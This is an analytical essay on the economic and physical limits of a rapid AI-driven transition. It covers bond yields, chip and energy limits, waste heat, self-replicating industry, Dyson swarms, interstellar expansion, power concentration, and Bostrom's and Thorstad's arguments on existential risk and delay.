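Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Comparing yields just before and after a release removes slow-moving influences such as government debt. But there were few releases, and other news may have arrived in the same weeks. A release also moves prices only to the extent that it differs from what investors expected, so an impressive model could lower yields if investors had hoped for a better one.

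Real interest rates have since risen. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found in July 2026 that ten-year rates were elevated, though not clearly outside their historical range. The rise could reflect expectations of faster growth, but heavy borrowing to build data centres would also raise rates.

Corporate investment suggests more optimism than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about twice as much in 2026. Firms that spend this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculated that the spending made sense if the firms expected a boom that would raise AI-sector productivity about 2.7-fold.

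Their method assumes that the firms are investing sensibly, so a bubble would count as evidence of a coming boom. The economist Jared Bernstein thinks a bubble is probable. According to IBTimes UK, he puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thinks it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its investment. In the same conversation, which Krugman (2026) published in full in *bubbel trubbel*, Furman said he changed his mind from day to day but kept his own savings in a global share fund.

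## Physical limits and how quickly they could be reached

Even if machines removed every economic bottleneck, the laws of physics would eventually stop growth, which is one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting the singularity. How much this matters depends on how far the limits are above the present level and how fast a civilisation could approach them. A civilisation would reach a limit a trillion times today's level in about 2,800 years at 1% growth a year, or in 105 years at 30%. Bostrom calls the end point technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows.

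### The least energy a computation can use

Computers turn electricity into heat, and some of that heat is unavoidable. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

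The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws that govern particles never destroy information, so an erased bit ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Some logical operations erase information automatically. For example, AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and there is no way to tell which from the output.

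A computer can avoid this loss by keeping its inputs. A Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the gate has erased nothing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this can carry out any computation, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum on the energy that computing needs. But in practice every computer makes errors, and correcting them erases bits. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off much less heat than ordinary ones, but mainstream chips don't use them.

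Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter has a total energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*², from which Lloyd calculated a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Nobody is likely to build such a computer. It would have to convert all its mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at hundreds of millions of degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

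Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, this computer would still give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 160 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. It could work only if almost every operation were reversible. Lloyd's numbers therefore show that no basic law will stop progress in computing soon, but they are a poor guide to what engineers could achieve.

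### Nearer limits for chips and AI

Much lower limits apply to the kind of chip that companies make today. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more efficient such chips could become. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all processors. They added up the two main energy costs of a simple calculation with 4-bit numbers:

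- **Switching transistors.** A calculation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. Each wastes at least 10 times Landauer's minimum, and perhaps 350 times, because a transistor that worked at the minimum would be unreliable.
- **Charging the wires between transistors.** This cost rises with the length of the wires and with the square of the voltage.

The central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. It came from repeating the calculation many times with random values drawn from a plausible range for each quantity. The true figure could easily be around 40 or 1,000. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

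The limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues put the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the chips became free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. With the 200-fold gain in efficiency, it would be about 2,200 times cheaper at the same electricity price. The estimate leaves out reversible chips, which could do better.

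Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) also covers software and the number of chips. It measures progress in effective compute, computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹²-fold | AI learns far more efficiently than a human brain |
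| Better chips | 10²-fold, or 10⁶-fold near Landauer's bound | No reversible computing |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 10⁵-fold | Solar power multiplies energy supply 3,000-fold, and AI's share of it rises 100-fold |
| More chips, powered from space | 10¹⁴-fold | Collectors capture the Sun's whole output |

Together these come to about 10²³ using energy collected on Earth and 10³² using the whole Sun. Forethought describes the estimate as rough, and the software figure is the most speculative part. It compares the 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning with 10²⁹ for a future AI model, a factor of 10⁵. The rest comes from guesses about how much better than a brain an ideal learner could be. If software could improve only 10⁵-fold, the total on Earth would fall from 10²³ to 10¹⁶, which still leaves room for enormous growth.

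Software matters most to a rapid transition because improving it requires no new factories. A 10¹²-fold improvement is about 40 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and progress follows the basic model of automated research, with *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, set to 0.5. The 40 doublings then take 14 years if the returns to research, *r*, are 1.2, and 209 years if *r* is 0.8. Both paths lead to the same limit, so a high limit is very weak evidence of how soon anyone would reach it.

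### Energy and waste heat

The world uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, of power. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, and the Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times present use. At a constant growth rate, the time to reach a limit is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would equal the sunlight reaching Earth in ln(8,700)/ln(1.023), or about 400 years.

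| Growth in energy use per year | 6°C of warming from waste heat | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 years | 910 years | 3,070 years |
| 2.3% | 275 years | 400 years | 1,350 years |
| 10% | 66 years | 95 years | 320 years |
| 30% | 24 years | 35 years | 117 years |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 9 years | 13 years | 44 years |

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, chose the 2.3% growth rate because it is close to the historical trend and multiplies energy use by ten each century. If growth continued at that rate, energy use would equal the output of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years after it equalled the Sun's. This is impossible, because even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Murphy does not expect growth to approach these limits. He notes that it has already slowed over the past 50 years, and thinks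 energy use may peak within decades as fossil fuels run down.

Waste heat is the first limit in the table. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat warms it until radiation balances the supply again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

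Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1

Here *T*₀ is the original temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), *Q* is waste heat per square metre and *F* is the sunlight the planet absorbs per square metre, about 238 watts. Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, negligible compared with the 2.7 watts from human greenhouse gases. If energy use rose about 500-fold, waste heat would reach 20 watts per square metre and warm the Earth by 6°C. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of this size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42°C of warming, the planet could start to lose its water to space. By Murphy's similar calculation, the oceans would reach boiling point after just over 400 years of 2.3% annual growth in energy use.

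The formula applies to fossil fuels, nuclear power and energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add at most 30% as much heat for the same amount of energy, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They cause warming mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Perfectly black panels covering the whole planet would still warm it by about 27°C in this model.

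#### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 that people could rank civilisations by their energy use. In the modern version of his scale, a civilisation that uses *P* watts has the level

*K* = log₁₀(*P*/10⁶)/10

On Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, level 1 is a power use of 10¹⁶ watts, and each step of 1 is a ten-billionfold increase. Humanity is at 0.73, and the Sun's whole output corresponds to 2.06.

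Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet would make it uninhabitable at a level of 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. This looks like a units error. Level 0.9 is 10¹⁵ watts, or 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. By their own formula, that would cause only about 0.6°C of warming, compared with 6°C at level 1.0 and 42°C at level 1.1.

Even with this correction, energy use on Earth could rise to only a few hundred times today's amount before the heat became dangerous. That would be enough for everyone alive to live far more richly than people in today's wealthiest countries do. Anything close to level 2 would have to happen in space.

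### Whether value can grow without energy

At 2% a year the world economy doubles every 35 years. Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, calculated that another 8,200 years of this growth would make it 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and even light could not reach another large galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach this size in less than 250 years, and if it doubled every month, in about 20 years.

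Karnofsky concluded that present growth is a brief episode that must end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion that reaches physical limits. His calculation is good evidence that the episode is brief, but it does not favour any of the three endings. Growth could gradually stop over the next two thousand years without violating any law of physics. His case for an explosion rests on the historical acceleration of growth, for which the evidence is much weaker.

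Readers disagreed about whether the calculation showed anything. Karnofsky reports in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that some thought it obvious that growth must slow long before then, while others replied that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. A song or a medical discovery can be worth far more than an earlier one that took the same energy to produce.

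Murphy answers that efficiency has limits and that people will always need physical things. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. If half the economy depends on physical resources that have stopped growing, and total output still rises tenfold each century, the physical share will fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing compared with incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price.

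Murphy's argument shows that essential goods would not become free, but not that growth would stop. Economists calculate growth by weighting each sector by its share of spending. If people always spent a quarter of their income on physical goods that never increased, and everything else improved by 3% a year, measured growth would be about 2.25% a year indefinitely. Growth would stop only if the other goods and services also stopped improving.

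Gains in the value produced from each joule would eventually have to stop, though perhaps much later than growth in energy use. If civilisation used the energy of every star in the galaxy, an economy 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's would still need about 10⁴⁶ times as much value from each joule. Some people object that atoms are the wrong thing to count, since 233 atoms with two states each have more than 10⁷⁰ possible arrangements. But this objection requires value to rise with the number of possible arrangements, and nearly all of them would be useless. A comment on a forum copy of *This Can't Go On* mentions a paper, co-written with Anders Sandberg, that derives limits on value from more fundamental physics.

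Economic value could keep growing for a long time after energy use levelled off, but not at 2% a year for another 8,200 years. The case for a rapid transition doesn't depend on how long growth could last. It requires only a large and fast increase, and the Sun alone could supply 19 trillion times as much energy as people use now.

### Factories that build more factories

Reaching these limits quickly would require industry to expand much faster than it ever has. If robots ended the shortage of workers, factories could make both the robots and the machinery for more factories, so industry could grow as fast as it could copy itself.

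In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast that would be. He assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do at a competitive cost, and argued that AGI could also control robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder's growth estimate uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making aluminium, for example, takes ore, electricity and machinery, each of which needs other inputs. Companion tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a system can grow together. Binder applied this method with robots and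 computer chips in place of workers, and found that output could double about once a year with 2017 technology. When he included construction delays, doubling still took well under two years.

This is many times faster than China grew even in its best years, mainly because people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, while Binder's economy reinvests everything. If it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, a doubling would take closer to two years.

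The start would be slower, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Once energy use was doubling every year, waste heat would become a serious problem within about a decade. By then physical output could have grown far more than tenfold, the increase Binder thinks would give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American.

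Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar reached a similar estimate for robots in their essay *The Industrial Explosion*, and went on to consider better technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss three phases:

1. AI systems direct human workers, which raises output without many robots. Davidson and Hadshar thought this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years.
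2. Robots replace the human workers, and automated factories build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that they could double about once a year with present technology, and faster as people and machines gained experience.
3. Machines build things atom by atom and copy themselves within days or weeks, as many living things do.

Davidson thinks the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger for industry than for software, because copying factories raises output even if nobody has a new idea, whereas software improves only when someone finds a better method. The third phase is much more speculative than the second. Bacteria and insects show that rapid copying is physically possible, but they do not produce industrial equipment such as power stations. A weekly doubling time could not last long on Earth, because energy use doubling weekly from today's level would produce 6°C of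 waste-heat warming within about nine weeks.

All these estimates assume that:

- AI can do all the thinking that production requires, including the control of machinery
- factories can make suitable robots in large numbers without needing scarce materials or human skills
- owners reinvest most of the output instead of consuming it
- mines, power stations and every other supplier can expand at the same pace
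- governments allow the expansion, or at least one large country does.

The fourth assumption is harder to defend than Binder suggests. He points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. But input-output tables record only what industries use at their present size, not how long it takes to find an ore body, connect a power grid or debug a new kind of factory. If such steps took several years in even one essential industry, the whole system would double more slowly. Binder's figure is therefore stronger evidence for growth several times faster than in any past boom than for growth of 100% a year.

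Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions another version of the argument, in which superhuman AI invents radical new technologies within a couple of years. It considers it plausible that automated AI research would produce superhuman AI, but doubts that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main constraint on physical technology. This is a stronger objection to the third phase than to the second, because Binder's calculation requires no inventions beyond AGI and the robots it controls.

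### Collecting the Sun's energy

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors. Murphy's blog, Do the Math, notes that a solid shell 4 millimetres thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need as much material as the Earth contains. A swarm of separate thin mirrors closer to the Sun would need far less.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how long it would take to build such a swarm from the planet Mercury. They made two general assumptions about future technology: that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can automate any task. They then made five assumptions about the project itself:

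- The collectors deliver a third of the energy they receive.
- Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the delivered energy goes into launching material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors.

The new collectors send energy back to Mercury, which allows faster launches. Sunlight near Mercury carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, and launching a kilogram takes about 9 million joules. On these assumptions, a square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more square kilometres. About six of these five-year rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's full calculation gives 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years.

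The total time barely depends on the efficiencies. If each round multiplied the collectors by 70 instead of 700, the work would take about 45 years. The length of each round matters much more. With 50-year rounds, the project would take about three centuries.

A less obvious assumption is that only energy is in short supply. For the collectors to increase 700-fold in five years, the mines, refineries and launchers must grow just as fast, doubling about every six months. This is at least twice as fast as Binder estimates for industry on Earth. Covering the Sun would take about 55 years if the equipment on Mercury doubled every year, and about 110 years if it doubled every two years.

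Waste heat is also a problem on Mercury. Taking the planet apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the launchers wasted a tenth of that amount as heat over the final four years, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate it away, hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the surface at about 700°C would make the work take more than a thousand years, unless engineers built radiators much larger than the planet.

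Thinner mirrors would largely solve this. Armstrong and Sandberg's design spreads half of Mercury into a layer equivalent to half a millimetre of iron, but they note that most of each mirror could be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Enough of that film to surround the Sun would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If supports and generators brought the total to a hundredth of the planet, launching that material would take about 20 years with Mercury's surface at 700°C. Building a swarm within a few decades therefore does not clearly violate any physical limit, though dismantling a whole planet in that time probably would.

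Keeping the swarm's collectors from colliding would also be difficult. According to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), the astronomer Brian Lacki studies how swarms could fail. To catch light going in every direction, collectors need orbits at many different angles, so they would meet at speeds comparable to their orbital speed, nearly 50 kilometres a second at Mercury's distance. Only a limited number of belts can fit around a star without crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg thought careful coordination and small course corrections would be enough to prevent collisions. A civilisation could also stop at a few belts. Capturing 1% of the Sun's output would provide about 190 billion times as much energy as people use now.

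### Beyond the solar system

The six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's title is the time the finished swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed the replicator could weigh as little as 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak that produces more acorns. Launchers in the solar system would accelerate the probes, which would carry fuel only for slowing down.

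| Fuel for slowing down | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Collecting time, 30-gram replicator | Collecting time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The heavier replicator comes from a 1980 design that used much more cautious assumptions and took 500 years to copy itself. The gap between the last two columns shows how much the famous six hours depends on an extremely light machine that nobody knows how to build. An acorn also has soil, water and air to grow in, while the replicator might have only a bare asteroid. The plan further assumes that:

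- probes can still work after millions or billions of years in space
- they can survive collisions with dust, or the senders launch enough spares
- launchers can accelerate them to at least half the speed of light at 50% efficiency
- someone wants to do it.

Even 11,400 years is short on a cosmic scale, so the project would remain feasible for a patient civilisation with heavy machines. Armstrong and Sandberg see this as a puzzle, because civilisations in more than two and a half million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and there is no sign that any did. Such civilisations may be extremely rare, but the lack of any sign of them is also some evidence that expansion is harder or less attractive than these calculations suggest.

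Growth has to slow down once it depends on reaching new stars, whatever the technology. Nothing travels faster than light, so after *t* years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years and a volume of (4/3)π*t*³ cubic light years. If stars are spread evenly, the resources within reach therefore grow at most with the cube of time, at a rate of 3/*t* per year. This is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand.

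Exponential growth would soon outrun the number of stars a civilisation could reach. There are roughly 17,000 stars within 100 light years of the Sun, but a civilisation that used all of one star's energy output and kept doubling its energy use every year would need more than that after 15 years. Within the galaxy, growth would slow further because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc. Once the civilisation had spread beyond the disc's thickness, it could expand only sideways, and the number of stars within reach would grow with the square of time rather than the cube. The expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach, so even a civilisation that expanded at almost the speed of light would eventually run out of new places to go.

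## What a sudden transition would mean for humanity

If machines made technology advance ten times as fast as it does now, the effect on people would depend partly on what did not speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which a century of technical progress happens in a decade, while elections, treaties and human thought keep roughly their present pace.

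### A century of progress in a decade

In one thought experiment, everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. If politics speeds up too, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

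The danger comes from uneven acceleration, because if everything accelerated equally, the same history would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another way to picture this, in which the century has its real length and all its inventions, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, unless the world agrees to slow down. Their calculation uses Jones's equation with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4, so the returns to research are only 0.31. By their figures, a century of ordinary progress raises incomes about 2.7-fold. To fit this into ten years, research effort would have to grow about 500-fold by the end of the decade. A factor of about 20 accounts for the faster pace, and another 25 or so makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Their own estimate is 1,000-fold,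 which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They expect AI's research capacity to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after it matches people's.

That leaves a huge margin, but only if thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories. Their equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If it were 0.5, with equipment fixed and making up 30% of research inputs, unlimited AI researchers could raise total research input only 3.3-fold, and the century of progress would take more than 30 years. In any case, mathematics and computer science would probably speed up most, and fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up least.

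### Weapons, power and claims in space

New weapons are dangerous partly because defences may take longer to deploy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at machine speed.

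MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider armed drones the size of a large beetle. They calculate that one for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so someone could build the swarm in secret. They mistakenly halved the volume of each drone, so the swarm would need slightly more than one hangar, but this hardly weakens their point. Even defensive technology could cause a war. A country with a reliable missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival that expected it to build one might attack first.

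Governments have usually had years to respond to such problems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If weapons developed ten times as fast but diplomacy did not speed up, negotiators would face 230 years' worth of weapons development, measured at the earlier pace, in the time it took to agree on one treaty.

Concentrated power is a danger even if the technology works exactly as its owners want. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. It could also help a regime last, because a ruler could keep copying the same obedient system instead of relying on supporters who grow old and change their minds.

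Fast growth could also concentrate power in a leading country. If two economies follow the same exponential path and one starts a year earlier, the ratio of their outputs stays constant, but with super-exponential growth it rises. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, output follows e^(*t*²) and one country is a single period ahead. Its output is 20 times its rival's after one period and about 150 times after two.

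This example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, rivals copy ideas, hire one another's staff and use published models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. But the same delay leaves a follower further behind as progress speeds up. If AI advanced ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the present rate.

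Claims to space resources could turn a short lead into a permanent one. So little of the Sun's output reaches the Earth that industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on the ground. Whoever claimed those resources first could become dominant without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which still benefits from the land it gained between the mid-1500s and 1900, when its territory grew about 50-fold, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours.

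They think the first settlers of other star systems might keep them indefinitely, because a cloud of dust would destroy attackers arriving at close to the speed of light. This part of the argument is much more speculative. A defender would have to know roughly when and from where the attack was coming, and nobody has experience of such a war. Claims within the solar system are a nearer problem, which does not depend on this argument.

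### Which problems can wait for better machines

If AI becomes much more capable than people and does what they intend, it might solve humanity's other problems. Early work on anything except AI safety would then be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument in some cases. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

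They argue that we cannot leave a problem for AI to solve if the problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, someone trying to seize power might need only moderately capable AI, because they would already have money, staff or an army. More capable AI would come too late to help if that person controlled it.

Some problems can only be solved before they arise. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials stay in office for years. Some agreements become impossible once people know who is winning. Before the outcome is clear, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but afterwards the winner has little reason to share.

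Space belongs in this second group. Large-scale settlement may be decades away, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. They suggest that countries agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system without broad international consent, so that the hardest question, how to divide other star systems, can be decided later by people with better advice.

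The test is useful because it does not require predicting exactly when AI will surpass people, but it does require some idea of the order in which technologies will arrive, which is also hard to predict. Preparing for a problem that later AI would have solved easily wastes some effort, whereas a power grab that nobody prepared for could be irreversible. This favours preparing for any problem that would be difficult to undo.

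### Technological maturity and the cost of delay

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave great moral importance to technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows. He defined an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also a civilisation never reaching maturity, or reaching it in a form that leaves most of its possible value unrealised. A permanent worldwide dictatorship with perfect technology could therefore count as one.

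Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had earlier estimated how many potential lives could be lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, so every century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. With only biological humans, 10 billion around each star, the loss would still be more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

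Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last *L* years, a delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*L*. Reducing extinction risk by *p* is therefore worth a delay of up to *pL* years. For a future of a billion years, a reduction of one percentage point is worth up to 10 million years of delay.

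The argument holds whether or not simulated minds are possible, because both kinds of loss shrink in the same proportion if the future contains fewer people. But it does depend on caring about people who might never exist. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which our main moral duties are to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms the people alive at the time, and the loss of later generations does not count.

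Bostrom recognised that speed matters much more if only people alive now count, because they might die before the benefits arrive. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced technology would have saved all of them, a year's delay would lead to roughly as many expected deaths among people alive now as an extra 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only about 1.4 years, compared with 10 million years if future people also count.

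The true figure for present people is probably higher than 1.4 years, because even very good medicine could not prevent every death immediately, and because many of those who die each year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young. But someone who expected AI to greatly extend lifespans would still have a serious reason to resist a long delay.

### Whether the danger would pass

Bostrom's trade-off assumes that a civilisation that survives the present danger will last a very long time. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argued that many writers who worry about extinction weaken this assumption by holding that the risk is high. If it is high in every century, avoiding disaster in this one leaves humanity facing a high risk again in the next.

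Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which comes to 4. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise the total to 5. If the risk were only 1% per century, the total would rise from 99 to 100. In both cases, making this century safe adds exactly one century to the expected total, which is a great deal but far less than Bostrom's astronomical figures.

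Reducing risk this century is far more valuable if risk falls in later centuries. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by one percentage point, assuming that every later century is equally valuable.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected future after this century's danger | Value of one percentage point less risk now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
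| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 0.00001% | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires the risk to fall to about one in ten million per century. Supporters of his conclusion therefore usually believe that humanity is in a brief "time of perils", Carl Sagan's phrase. In their view, people gained the power to destroy themselves before the means to prevent it, and the danger will pass if they survive long enough.

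There are some reasons to think that civilisation would be safer after a fast transition. A technologically mature civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to discover. If it spread to many stars, an ordinary disaster could not destroy all of it. Highly capable AI could also watch for engineered diseases and other threats.

Thorstad doubts that these effects would reduce risk far enough or soon enough. Settlements on Mars would be vulnerable to the same hostile AI as cities on Earth. Even a mature civilisation would have dangerous weapons, and no earlier technology has reduced every threat to humanity by nearly as much as required.

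His calculation is a strong objection to claims that safety has astronomical value whatever happens later, but it does not show that the risk will stay high. If a civilisation's resources grew with the cube of time, as they might while it spread between stars, halving the long-term risk would make the expected future 16 times as large, compared with twice as large if resources stayed constant. The case for astronomical value would then depend even more strongly on a very low long-term risk.

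Permanent institutions and incorruptible AI guardians could keep the risk close to zero for millions of years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse list similar technologies as ways for a bad regime to entrench itself. The more completely a civilisation protects itself from change, the more important it is that its values are good when it does so.

### Growth as a danger and as a protection

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argued that if the danger is temporary, faster growth would often carry humanity through it more safely. If a certain level of technology creates a constant risk, as the existence of nuclear weapons does, growing faster shortens the time people are exposed to it, because they sooner reach a level at which they may be safer.

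Other risks come from invention itself. A dangerous experiment may fail with the same probability whether researchers do it this year or in fifty years. Faster progress doesn't change the total risk of such experiments unless haste makes each one more dangerous.

To compare these cases, suppose the annual risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *m*. Suppose also that, at today's speed, getting through a dangerous stretch of technological development takes 100 years, with a risk of 0.5% a year.

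| How annual risk depends on speed | Total risk over 100 years | Total risk if progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (*m* = 0) | 39% | 5% |
| Rises with the square root (*m* = 0.5) | 39% | 15% |
| Rises in proportion (*m* = 1) | 39% | 39% |
| Rises with the square (*m* = 2) | 39% | 99% |

Faster progress therefore reduces total risk when *m* is below 1 and increases it when *m* is above 1. The compressed century suggests *m* could be above 1 for a very fast transition. Governments that can cope with one new weapon every ten years might fail if ten arrived in a single year. At more ordinary speeds, *m* might well be lower.

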